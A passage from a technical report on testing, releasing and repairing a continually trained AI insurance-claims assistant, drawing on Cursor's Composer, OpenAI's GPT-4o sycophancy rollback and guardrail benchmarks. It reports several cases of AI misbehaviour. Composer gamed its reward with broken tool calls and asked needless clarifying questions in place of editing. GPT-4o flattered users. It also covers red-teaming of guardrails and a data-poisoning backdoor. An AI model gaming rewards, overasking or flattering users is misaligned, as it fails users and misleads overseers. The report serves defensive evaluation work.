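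This speed makes a two-week quarantine impossible. Cursor trains this quickly because training works best on data from the version of the model being trained, and older data increases the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. In a comparison between groups of users, the method increased the share of Composer's edits that users kept by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

Composer makes tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. A failed attempt received a negative reward, which made similar attempts less likely, but a discarded example received no reward, so training never made broken calls less likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

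Composer also learned to ask the user for clarification instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often the right response to an unclear request, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the change in its monitoring and revised the reward.

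Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch than artificial tests do, because people who want working software will object. They add that the reward must capture what users want. Even that would not be enough for the insurer, whose customers may not object to being overpaid.

### Giving every outcome a training value

An earlier Cursor system shows how to avoid the gap. It suggests code as the user types, and sometimes the best choice is to suggest nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified set of rewards: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the system shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

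$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Showing a suggestion is better than staying silent only when $p$ is above 25%. The designers chose the value of silence, so they know when training will favour it. The new model, trained with a more complicated version of this reward, made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

If the insurer trains its assistant with rewards, it can do the same for every result, including those it would be tempted to throw away. The first three penalties below are the error costs used earlier, and the others are invented:

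| Result | Training value |
|---|---:|
| Overpayment | −200 |
| Refusal of a valid claim | −120 |
| Needless referral to staff | −6 |
| Output that the payment service can't read | −12 |
| Question to the customer | −2, plus the value of the final decision |
| Correct payment, refusal or referral | 0 |
| Right outcome not yet known | None; hold the record |

If the insurer left referrals out of training, the assistant could avoid every penalty by referring all difficult claims, and eventually the easy ones too. Unreadable output has a larger penalty than a needless referral because staff have to handle the claim in both cases, but with a clear referral they at least know why. Asking a question has a small penalty, so it is worthwhile only if the answer is likely to prevent a mistake with a larger one.

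The insurer can still exclude bad input, as long as the decision doesn't depend on what the assistant did. For example, it can drop every message that ends in the middle of a word, because the assistant can't affect which messages are dropped by responding differently. But if it drops every case in which the assistant's output was invalid, the assistant can avoid a penalty by producing invalid output. The insurer should therefore record, for each exclusion, whether the fault was in the customer's message or in the assistant's response.

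Held records need a deadline, perhaps 60 days, after which staff must establish the right outcome. Difficult claims take the longest to settle, and if they stay on hold forever, the assistant is never penalized for its mistakes on them. This is the same gap that Cursor had to close.

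## Testing the guardrail before it is relied on

So far, this report has assumed that the guardrail catches 95% of bad messages and rejects 2% of valid ones. Before the guardrail rejects a real customer's message, the insurer has to measure both rates on messages that the guardrail's builders have never used. The insurer also has to test the learning filter this way, measuring how often it wrongly allows or blocks learning from a message.

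### Collecting and labelling the messages

The test set needs five groups of messages:

- valid claims, including short, badly spelled and unusual ones;
- borderline cases, such as a claim without an invoice because a neighbour did the repair;
- malformed claims, with a separate set for each kind of fault;
- plainly out-of-scope messages, such as a request for a cover letter;
- disguised out-of-scope messages, such as the same request worded as a question about a claim.

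The last two groups must stay separate because *OffTopicEval* showed that a model can refuse nearly all plain requests but few disguised ones. Well-formed false claims, such as the invoice for an invented repair, belong in a separate report because the message alone doesn't show that they are false.

Before anyone runs the guardrail, three staff members should independently use the input specification to label every message with the right action: decide the claim, ask the customer, refer it to staff or redirect it. If they disagree because a rule is unclear, the insurer should rewrite the rule.

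Simple agreement between labellers can look better than it is when bad messages are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people each mark 3% of messages as bad and agree on 96% of all messages. Chance alone would produce $0.97^2 + 0.03^2$, or 94.2%, so kappa is only 0.31. The labellers in Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reached 0.89 on 145 prompts.

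Wrong labels distort the results. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a benchmark that labelled many harmless prompts as harmful, so a guardrail that correctly let them through appeared to miss harmful ones. The insurer should settle the labels before testing the guardrail, because rechecking only its apparent mistakes can raise its score but not lower it. A language model can suggest labels, but people should make the final decision, as they did in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

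### Keeping test sources separate

Testing a guardrail on new messages from the same sources as its training data can overstate how well it works. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 public datasets to recognise malicious prompts. On new prompts from the same datasets, one classifier ranked malicious prompts above harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.997. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912.

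Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A second classifier, trained to identify the dataset, was right 96.6% of the time. Similarly, if all the insurer's malformed examples came from the faulty mail gateway and all its valid ones from the web form, its classifier might learn to reject email. To check for this, the insurer can leave out one gateway, form or month at a time, train on the rest and test on the part it left out.

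Another problem with public test sets is that a guardrail's makers may have trained it on them. In *GuardNet* (2026), one detector scored perfectly on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 other examples. *GuardNet* attributes the drop to memorisation, but a mismatch of tasks may explain part of it. The detector was built to recognise attempts to manipulate a model, whereas the 200 examples were plain harmful and harmless requests.

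### Which figures to report

One accuracy figure is almost useless when bad messages are rare. The table compares three guardrails on a day with 9,900 valid messages and 100 bad ones, at the earlier prices of $200 for a miss and $5 for a false rejection:

| Guardrail | Misses | False rejections | Accuracy | Cost of errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | $20,000 |
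| Lenient | 50 | 10 | 99.4% | $10,050 |
| Strict | 5 | 198 | 98.0% | $1,990 |

The strict guardrail is by far the best choice even though it has the lowest accuracy. The insurer should therefore report the miss rate for each kind of bad message and the false rejection rate for each kind of valid message, with the number of tests behind each figure.

An average over risk categories can also hide large differences between them. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guardrails on harmless text under the rules of FINRA, which regulates US brokers. LlamaGuard 4 wrongly flagged 38% of it on average, but the rate was 15% in one category and 60% in another. Two other guardrails had no false positives in any category, but they may have flagged almost nothing, so a false rejection rate should be reported together with a miss rate.

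The insurer should separately count the messages for which the guardrail gives no verdict. Young found that two of ten guard models answered the message instead of classifying it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. The insurer should also report the delay that the slowest 1% of messages exceed, as well as the average or median, because if only 5% of messages go to a slow language-model judge, the median won't reflect the delay the judge adds.

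All these figures must come from the threshold that the insurer will use. AUC covers all thresholds at once, so it can be high even if the chosen one rejects too many customers. *Gate AI* (2026) uses a more practical rule. It chooses the threshold with the best combined score among those that wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless messages, then applies it unchanged to every dataset. The limit is there because, according to operators, people start to ignore or bypass the detector above about 1%. For the insurer, 1% would mean 99 needless referrals a day.

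### How many tests are enough

Suppose the guardrail misses none of 300 malformed messages. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The result is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, the limit $p$ after $n$ tests without a miss satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

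If the guardrail still misses nothing when the number of tests rises from 300 to 3,000, the upper limit on its miss rate falls from about 1% to about 0.1%. At 100 malformed messages a day, a 1% miss rate would mean an average of one miss a day, and a 0.1% rate would mean one every ten days. A single miss in the 300 tests would raise the 1% limit to 1.6%.

These numbers apply to each kind of fault separately. Three hundred tests spread evenly over five kinds leave 60 for each, and no misses in 60 tests is compatible with a miss rate of 5%. Measuring false rejections takes more messages, because the insurer needs to know the rate and not just that it is low. If the true rate is 2%, measuring it to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 valid messages.

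The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If someone makes 300 messages by filling in ten templates with different names, and all the messages from one template pass or fail together, there are only ten independent tests. Finding no misses in ten tests is compatible with a miss rate of 26%.

Most importantly, the tests must resemble live input. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a guardrail that judges AI agents' replies by their similarity to other text. It raised no false alarms on 192 legitimate replies, which suggests a true false-alarm rate below 1.6%. When the researchers changed the request templates and document formats, it flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from one model and 69 of 192 (36%) from another. The researchers had set the threshold using the first 192 replies, which made a low rate more likely in that test, but sampling error there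 could not explain the 36% rate.

A detector's threshold can produce more false positives on new data than on the data used to set it. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used 200 prompts from a curated collection to set thresholds that should have flagged 5% of harmless prompts. One detector then flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the language model it monitored. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), a threshold set for 5% false positives in one subject area gave a median of 7% in others, but at least 26% in the worst twentieth of cases.

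The insurer should therefore set the threshold using a large sample of its own recent messages. If the sample has only 200 messages, a threshold that flags 1% of them depends on the scores of just two.

### Languages and customer groups

Each language and customer group needs enough messages to be tested separately. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) calculated in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that, if the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per group give an 80% chance of detecting one group with a rate 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same probability takes about 800 cases per group.

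Smaller tests produce gaps between groups by chance. With ten groups of 100 cases and a true error rate of 10% in each, the expected difference between the highest and lowest measured error rates is 9.2 percentage points. To judge whether an observed gap could be due to chance, the insurer can randomly shuffle the results among the groups many times, keeping each group's size the same, and count how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the observed one.

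The rates of missed and wrongly flagged statements both matter here too. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems on hate speech in eleven languages. The 8-billion-parameter version of the guard model Qwen3Guard missed 9% of hateful statements without offensive words in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters. It also flagged the fewest harmless statements in Hindi, so anyone looking only at false flags would have concluded that it served Hindi speakers best. Its makers designed it to judge requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech, so the absolute figures may not be a fair measure of its quality.

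### Generating malformed input

Staff tend to test for faults they have already seen. Fuzzing, a method from ordinary software testing, generates other faults automatically. A program damages valid claims at random, for example by deleting a field, swapping two dates, changing a number's sign, inserting characters from another alphabet or cutting the text short. Ending a 200-character email at each possible earlier point produces 199 shorter messages, some of which will resemble the suitcase claim.

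Nobody can label hundreds of thousands of messages by hand, so the program checks rules that must hold for any input. For example, every message must receive exactly one result, no payment may go out without an amount claimed, and no check may take longer than five seconds. When a message breaks a rule, the program can cut it down to the shortest version that still fails, which usually makes the cause easy to find.

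Some damaged messages are still valid claims, such as one that has lost only "kind regards". Rejecting such a message is a false rejection. People should check a sample of the generated messages for these cases, as in the paired-input test.

Fuzzing finds faults but doesn't measure how common they are. Even if the guardrail misses none of a million random edits, its miss rate on live messages remains uncertain, because the gateway and the customers don't make random edits. Once fuzzing has found a fault, the insurer can search its logs to see how often it occurs.

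### Replaying real messages

The insurer can also test the guardrail without affecting any customer. It can run the guardrail on logged messages and record the results without acting on them. A shadow run does the same with live messages while the existing process continues to handle them.

A replay is accurate only if the log contains the information the system had at the time. *Input threats*, part of the AI guidance from the security organisation OWASP, recommends recording the input, any processing before the model receives it, the model and prompt versions, the output and every addition to stored memory. The insurer also needs the policy records as they stood at that time, or a replay may reject a valid claim because the customer has since cancelled the policy. Privacy law may limit how long the insurer can keep these records.

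In a week, the guardrail with the earlier error rates would reject about 2,050 of 70,000 messages. Staff can check all of those, so the replay gives a good estimate of false rejections. Misses are harder to find because there are only about 35 among the 68,000 messages that passed. Staff should look most closely at the messages that only just passed. Suppose 2,000 messages scored just below the threshold, and staff find 8 bad ones in a random 500 of them. That suggests about 32 in all 2,000. If staff check another 500 from the remaining 66,000 and find none, up to 0.6% of that group, or about 400 messages, could still be bad. The replay therefore gives a poor estimate of misses, and the insurer still needs the separate set of known bad messages.

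A replay also can't show how customers respond to the guardrail. Some will correct a rejected message, some will give up, and a few will look for a way around it.

### Testing by people who adapt

A fixed test set overstates how well a guardrail protects against a determined person, who can learn from each rejection and change the next message. Fomin cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

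The insurer needs testers from outside the team that built the guardrail. They should have the same access as customers and a definite goal, such as obtaining payment for an item that the policy doesn't cover. Useful measures are the hours until the first success and the number of successes per thousand attempts. The share of messages that the guardrail blocks is much less useful, because one success after 999 failures gives the testers a message that others can copy.

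Anthropic used such testers for its Constitutional Classifiers, guardrails trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a version that mainly blocks help with weapons capable of mass casualties. A very cheap check, which uses the model's own internal numbers, screens every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The researchers compared four versions:

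| Version | Serious failures found | Attempts by testers | Live queries refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier that reads both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A guardrail failure counted as serious if one approach obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions. The final version's refusal figure comes from a month-long shadow run on live traffic. The last column compares the guardrails with each other. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final version adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

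Measuring all three together shows a trade-off. The final version refused slightly more live queries than the two-stage version before it, but used about an eighth as much computing power. The evidence that it is harder to defeat is weaker. At the previous generation's rate, testers would be expected to find 3.7 serious failures in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The target questions and rewards for testers also changed between rounds, which makes the rates harder to compare. Anthropic describes the final version's 0.05% refusal rate as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which could include harmful ones.

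### An independent comparison

Anthropic tested its own product, but Waibl and colleagues, who don't work for a guardrail company, compared 33 systems and found that none was best at everything. They repeated their tests for harmful content five times. Lakera Guard caught the most attempts to get around a model's rules (95.3%), but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the same style. PIGuard caught 92.1% of instructions planted to hijack a model, with a false alarm rate of only 0.3%.

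Newer or larger general models improved mostly by raising fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless requests in that style, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while both caught about 77% of the attacks. Costs varied widely but were small for a company of the insurer's size. At 10,000 messages a day, Qwen3Guard would cost about $1.30 and gpt-oss-120b about $0.60. Avoiding one false rejection a day would save $5, more than the $0.70 difference between the two models.

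The comparison didn't use live traffic, and the researchers labelled the data themselves. Results can also change greatly with different prompts. Qwen3Guard caught the most harmful requests in this comparison, but in Young's tests its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% (plus or minus about 8 points) on 145 new ones. Young suggests that the model may have trained on the public prompts but says this is unproven. The new prompts also placed harmful requests in ordinary professional settings, which probably made them harder to classify.

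Tests of harmful-content filters give the insurer only partial evidence, because they don't show whether a guardrail can recognise a suitcase claim with the repair cost missing or a harmless request for a cover letter. *OffTopicEval* is more relevant, but its messages were complete and readable, so it doesn't show whether a guardrail can recognise an incomplete claim.

### Testing the whole learning system

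A guardrail and a learning filter may not work well together even if each has been thoroughly tested on its own. Suppose the guardrail misses 20% of a certain kind of bad message and the filter, tested separately, admits 15%. If their mistakes are independent, 9 of 300 bad messages will reach the nightly update. But messages that look normal often get past both checks. In the worst case, every message that the filter would admit also gets past the guardrail, and 45 reach the update. If the assistant learns an error from 30 or more such examples, it will learn one in the worst case but not if the mistakes are independent.

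The earlier test on a copy put bad examples directly into the training data. An end-to-end test sends them in as messages:

1. Make two copies of the whole system, including its memory, running averages, guardrail, learning filter and update. Disconnect both from payments and outgoing mail.
2. Prepare 300 marked bad messages, such as wheel claims that break off before the repair cost. Keep the list of marked messages outside the copies, so that no check can use it.
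3. Send the same logged traffic to both copies, but add the marked messages to only one.
4. Simulate the customers' reactions, including five stars for overpayments.
5. Let both copies update for at least 30 simulated nights. With a 14-day quarantine, nothing from the first day can affect the model for two weeks.
6. Compare the copies on held-out cases, and repeat the whole test several times.

The insurer should count how many marked messages remain after the guardrail, after the decision, after the learning filter, and in the training data or stored notes. These counts show which check to repair. If the copy that received the marked messages later overpays 6% of held-out wheel claims and the other copy overpays 2%, the messages caused about 4 percentage points of error. The held-out cases should cover the same kinds of claim as the earlier test.

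The insurer should also rerun the guardrail's test set on both copies, since an update can change the guardrail's behaviour. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied guardrails that use a language model's internal numbers, as the low-compute first check in Anthropic's system does. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the guardrail. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would increase the insurer's false rejections from about 100 a day to 1,500. AUC never changed by more than 0.006, so checking only AUC would have missed the problem. The study used published model updates, and a single night's training may change much less, but small changes can add up.

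Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts solved the problem without new labels, as long as the stored prompts really were harmless. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 stored prompts with carefully chosen harmful ones, the guardrail caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts afterwards. A threshold set to flag 1% of the stored prompts leaves ten above it. If those ten are the harmful ones, the threshold rises above almost every other harmful prompt. The insurer should therefore never reset its threshold automatically from messages the guardrail has recently accepted.

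### Which tests to run first

Few teams can run every test before launch. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends first testing the behaviour that would do the most damage, and matches tests to six kinds of risk. It sets no numerical limits, and nobody has yet tested the framework across several organisations.

The insurer can rank the risks by multiplying the number of errors a day, the cost of each and the days until someone notices. A fault that causes one $340 overpayment a day and goes unnoticed for 30 days costs $10,200. One that causes 20 in a day but comes to light the next morning costs $6,800. One possible order for the claims assistant is:

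| Risk in the framework | First test for the claims assistant | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| Instability under change | End-to-end learning test | Errors spread to later claims unnoticed |
| Factual errors and omissions | Missing and damaged amounts, then fuzzing | Common, and each can cause a wrong payment |
| Privacy and security | Attempts to obtain invented customers' records | Rare, but nobody can undo a leak |
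| Bias and unfairness | Both error rates for each language and group | Customers who give up seldom complain |
| Adversarial misuse | Outside testers who adapt | One success can spread to many users |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Plain and disguised off-purpose requests | Usually costs little, except for medical or legal advice |

An insurer that had already suffered organised fraud would give adversarial misuse a higher priority. The framework recommends that whenever a tester's message defeats the guardrail, the team add it to a fixed set and rerun that set after every change. Rerunning the set shows whether an old fault has returned, but it can't measure how well the guardrail handles messages that testers haven't tried yet.

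Before testing, the insurer should decide which results will stop the launch. It might require no misses in 300 tests for each kind of malformed claim, false rejections below 1% in both English and Spanish, and no measurable change on held-out claims after 30 simulated nights. If it sets these limits after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose ones the guardrail has already met.

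## Releasing updates, detecting damage and undoing it

The launch tests cover only one version of the assistant, which the nightly update soon replaces. Each update is therefore a new release and needs its own checks, though these can be shorter than the launch tests.

### A procedure for each release

1. Save everything that affects decisions: the model's weights, running averages, stored notes, system prompt, guardrail thresholds and a list of the examples used in each update. If the insurer restored only the weights, the assistant would still retrieve the note that says to replace a suitcase when a wheel breaks.
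2. Run the saved version and the new one on the held-out test set.
3. Ask experienced claims staff to try the new version and write down anything that seems wrong, even if they can't explain it.
4. Release the new version to a random 5% of customers, with learning switched off. Otherwise the version that everyone gets will differ from the one that passed.
5. Go back to the saved version if any of the stopping conditions occurs.
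6. Extend the release to all customers, but keep the saved version ready to run.

Both versions decide the same held-out cases, so only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong can show which is better. Suppose that out of 3,000 cases, the new version gets 30 wrong that the old one got right and 12 right that the old one got wrong. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The insurer should also read the 30 new mistakes. If 25 of them are wheel claims, the assistant has probably learned one specific error.

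The limited release reduces the harm from faults that the held-out set misses. A version that adds 4 percentage points of error makes 400 extra wrong decisions a day if it handles all 10,000 messages, but only 20 if it handles 5% of them.

The insurer should write the stopping conditions before the release. They might include any payment above the invoice total, a refusal rate in either language 3 points above the saved version's, or more than a set number of overpayments in the daily review. At least one person on every shift needs the authority to stop the release without asking a manager. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, advises that a system should shut down automatically if nobody responds to its alert within a time set as safe. For the claims assistant, shutting down could mean queuing all claims for staff.

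### Frozen, periodic and continuous updating

A frozen system doesn't learn while in use, so bad input can't change it, but it also can't adapt when repair shops raise their prices. Its accuracy may fall until developers replace it. A periodic system learns in batches, perhaps every week or month. A continuous system learns after each message or within hours. Cursor's Composer, for example, has a five-hour cycle.

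Faster updating leaves less time to detect a bad version. Suppose the old version makes mistakes on 2% of claims, and staff review 100 decisions a day from the old version and 100 from the new one. The table shows how high the new version's error rate must be for this review to detect the rise four times out of five:

| Time between updates | Decisions reviewed from each version | Detectable error rate |
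|---|---:|---:|
| 1 day | 100 | 12% |
| 1 week | 700 | 4.7% |
| 30 days | 3,000 | 3.2% |

With nightly updates, a version could triple the error rate and staff would probably not notice before the next one replaced it. They could pool several nights' reviews, but by then later versions would have built on the error. The held-out test is much faster because it can run thousands of cases overnight, but it covers only the kinds of claim someone thought to include.

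The insurer can update different parts at different rates. It can update the average repair costs nightly, with the cap, because staff can quickly check a few dozen numbers and recalculate them if they are wrong. It can retrain the language model monthly, because errors in the weights are harder to find and remove. A useful correction to the model would then wait about two weeks on average, in addition to any quarantine.

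### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows that a release can pass most of its checks and still fail. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of honesty. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI described the failure first in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

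OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that score each answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

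Before the release, offline tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable test results over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

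The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI knew that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The problem was poor feedback, and neither account mentions an attack. People could have rated the answers sincerely and still pushed the model in the wrong direction, so limiting ratings per account or filtering out trolls would have done little to prevent this.

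The user trial was also a weak check on this fault. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If a model has learned to earn approval by flattery, a test that measures approval will tend to favour it. The insurer would make the same mistake if it trained its assistant on customer ratings and then released whichever version customers rated highest. It needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on customer satisfaction, such as the difference between each payment and the invoice.

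OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, such as unreliability and deception, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was hard to quantify and user trials looked good. It also promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- sometimes offer a new version first to volunteers;
- improve its offline tests and user trials;
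- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

In the first account, OpenAI also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

These are the company's own accounts, and they don't include how the model would have behaved without the rating signal. The case is strong evidence that a model can test well despite a serious fault, but weaker evidence about how much of the fault came from ratings.

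### What to monitor after a release

The insurer should monitor at least five things:

| Measure | What a change might mean |
|---|---|
| Rejection rate | A rise may come from a broken form or gateway, a fall from a guardrail that has stopped working |
| Mix of inputs | Customers have new needs, or a fault is damaging one kind of message |
| Payments, refusals and referrals by group | An update has harmed one language or age group |
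| Repeated sources | One gateway, repair shop or account supplies many similar examples |
| Held-out accuracy | The assistant has learned an error |

Each measure needs a normal range. With the earlier error rates, the guardrail rejects about 293 messages a day. If messages were independent, the standard deviation would be about 17, and a day with more than 344 rejections would be very unusual. Real traffic varies more, since people send different messages on Mondays and after storms. The insurer should therefore set its limits from several months of its own records.

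An alarm is a reason to read some of the claims, but it doesn't prove that the update did damage. If refusals of Spanish-language claims rise from 5% to 8%, the update may have harmed those customers, or an airline may have lost a flight's luggage, leading to many claims that the policy doesn't cover. Running the same claims through the saved version would help show which explanation is right.

AESIA distinguishes two kinds of change outside the system. In data drift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes. For example, the assistant might start to receive many claims for smart luggage with built-in batteries. In the other kind, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, so the same input $X$ now has a different right answer $Y$. A customer who leaves out the amount for a broken wheel should perhaps be offered $70 instead of $40, because repairs cost more. Testing on an old held-out set can miss both changes.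 The insurer should add recent claims to the set every month and report results on old and new cases separately.

### Slow drift

Comparing each version with yesterday's can miss a slow decline. Suppose the insurer blocks any update that lowers accuracy by more than half a percentage point, and each update lowers it by a tenth of a point. After 30 nights, accuracy has fallen from 96% to 93%, and no update has been blocked. If the insurer had compared every version with the original, it would have blocked the sixth update.

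Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this problem under the name "bio-creep", a term from drug testing. There, each new drug may be slightly worse than the last and still count as good enough. They measure a model $f$ by several scores $m_k$, such as the share of sick patients it identifies and the share of healthy ones it clears. A new model $f'$ is an acceptable replacement if

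$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f) - \varepsilon_k \quad\text{for every } k,$$

and if it is strictly better on at least one score. The margin $\varepsilon_k$ allows a small loss on one score in exchange for a gain on another. Repeated small losses can add up, and sampling error lets some updates pass that are worse than they look. If every nightly update for a year were unacceptable and each had a 5% chance of passing, about 18 would be approved by mistake.

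One simple policy compares each update with the version currently in use, so the standard can fall with every approval. Another compares each update with the first version, which stops accuracy from falling far below its starting point. But if the assistant improves from 96% to 98%, a later update could return it to 96% and still pass. In the simulations, accuracy often declined under simple policies without a guarantee on errors. Policies that checked updates against all earlier approved versions, with stricter statistical rules for repeated tests, controlled the decline and still approved most of the useful updates.

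Feng and colleagues assumed that the patients and the source of data stayed the same, which is an easier situation than the insurer's. Still, the insurer can keep the launch version and the best later version, and run both on each month's new cases. Their old scores alone wouldn't be enough, because a lower score this month might mean that the claims have become harder.

Small daily changes are also easier to detect if the insurer adds them up. Suppose staff review 200 decisions a day and normally find four mistakes. On each day $t$ they find $x_t$ mistakes and calculate

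$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 5).$$

The total $S$ starts at zero and usually stays low, because four mistakes a day is less than five. If the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, staff find an average of six mistakes a day and the total starts to climb. An alarm that goes off when $S$ passes 10 detects this rise after about ten days on average. An alarm that goes off on any day with 11 or more mistakes takes about 23 days. Each gives roughly one false alarm a year.

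### Repairing the system

Suppose the mail gateway starts cutting off messages on 1 March, and the guardrail and learning filter miss some of the truncated claims. With a 14-day quarantine, the first five bad examples enter the update on the night of 15 March. By the night of 20 March the assistant has learned from 30 of them, enough to cause a serious error. It makes many wrong decisions from 21 to 23 March, and staff notice on the evening of the 23rd.

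The insurer should first stop the system from learning, because otherwise another five bad examples will enter that night's update. It should also stop automatic payments for the affected claims, much as OpenAI changed its system prompt before the full rollback was ready. The insurer should save a copy of the damaged version and its logs for the investigation.

Next, the insurer must choose a version to restore. Yesterday's version would almost certainly be damaged too. To find the first version that visibly makes the error, the insurer can test one from the middle of the period, then one from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 30 saved versions, this takes about five tests. This would identify the update of 20 March, but the bad examples began to enter the training data on the 15th. The insurer should therefore trace them in the training records and restore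 the version saved on 14 March.

The insurer then removes the bad records and everything derived from them. These may include:

- training examples, including those still in quarantine;
- average repair costs;
- notes on the affected claims, and later notes that repeat their mistakes;
- a reward model trained on the customers' ratings;
- examples of "normal" messages used by the guardrail or learning filter.

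After the suitcase claim, the average of 51 wheel repairs was $46.67, and removing the false $380 is enough to return it to $40. The model's weights can't be corrected by subtraction, because each update started from the result of the one before, so the bad examples also changed how much the model learned from every good example that followed.

To find derived records, the insurer needs to know where each one came from. AESIA recommends tools that trace the origin of data, as well as backups and tools for restoring data, models and algorithms. The insurer can give each message an identifier and attach it to every example, note and average that the message affects. It should keep the bad messages in a separate store that no update can read, as evidence and as test cases for the repaired guardrail.

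After repairing the gateway, the insurer retrains the restored version on the good records. If staff confirmed 200 claims for each of the eight nightly updates from 15 to 22 March, the insurer can recover about 1,600 reliable examples. The new version then goes through the full release procedure. Training the damaged version on correct answers would be quicker, but it might leave part of the error. In the earlier experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 corrections weakened the backdoor but may not have removed it.

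### Reopening past decisions

Restoring the assistant doesn't correct what it has already decided. If it made 10,000 decisions a day for three days, and tests show that the damage added 4 percentage points of error, the expected number of additional wrong decisions is

$$3 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.04 = 1{,}200.$$

The estimate is only as precise as the test behind it. If the increase could be from 3 to 5 points, the expected number is between 900 and 1,500. The estimate is also correct only if the 4-point increase applies to all decisions. If it applies only to wheel claims, and there are 200 of those a day, the expected number is 24.

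To find the 1,200, the insurer can run all 30,000 cases through the restored version, with the customer records as they stood at the time. Staff then check the cases where the two versions disagree. If another 2% of decisions differ only because of randomness, there are about 1,800 to check. At five minutes each, this takes 150 hours, compared with 2,500 for all 30,000. Staff should also check a random sample of the cases where the versions agree, because both may be wrong. A smaller sample from 15 to 20 March would show whether errors had begun before anyone noticed them.

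The insurer should correct wrongful refusals first, because those customers are still waiting for money. It can reopen their claims without asking them to apply again, and extend any deadline they missed. Overpayments need more care, because a demand for repayment may itself be a mistake, and an honest customer may have spent the money.

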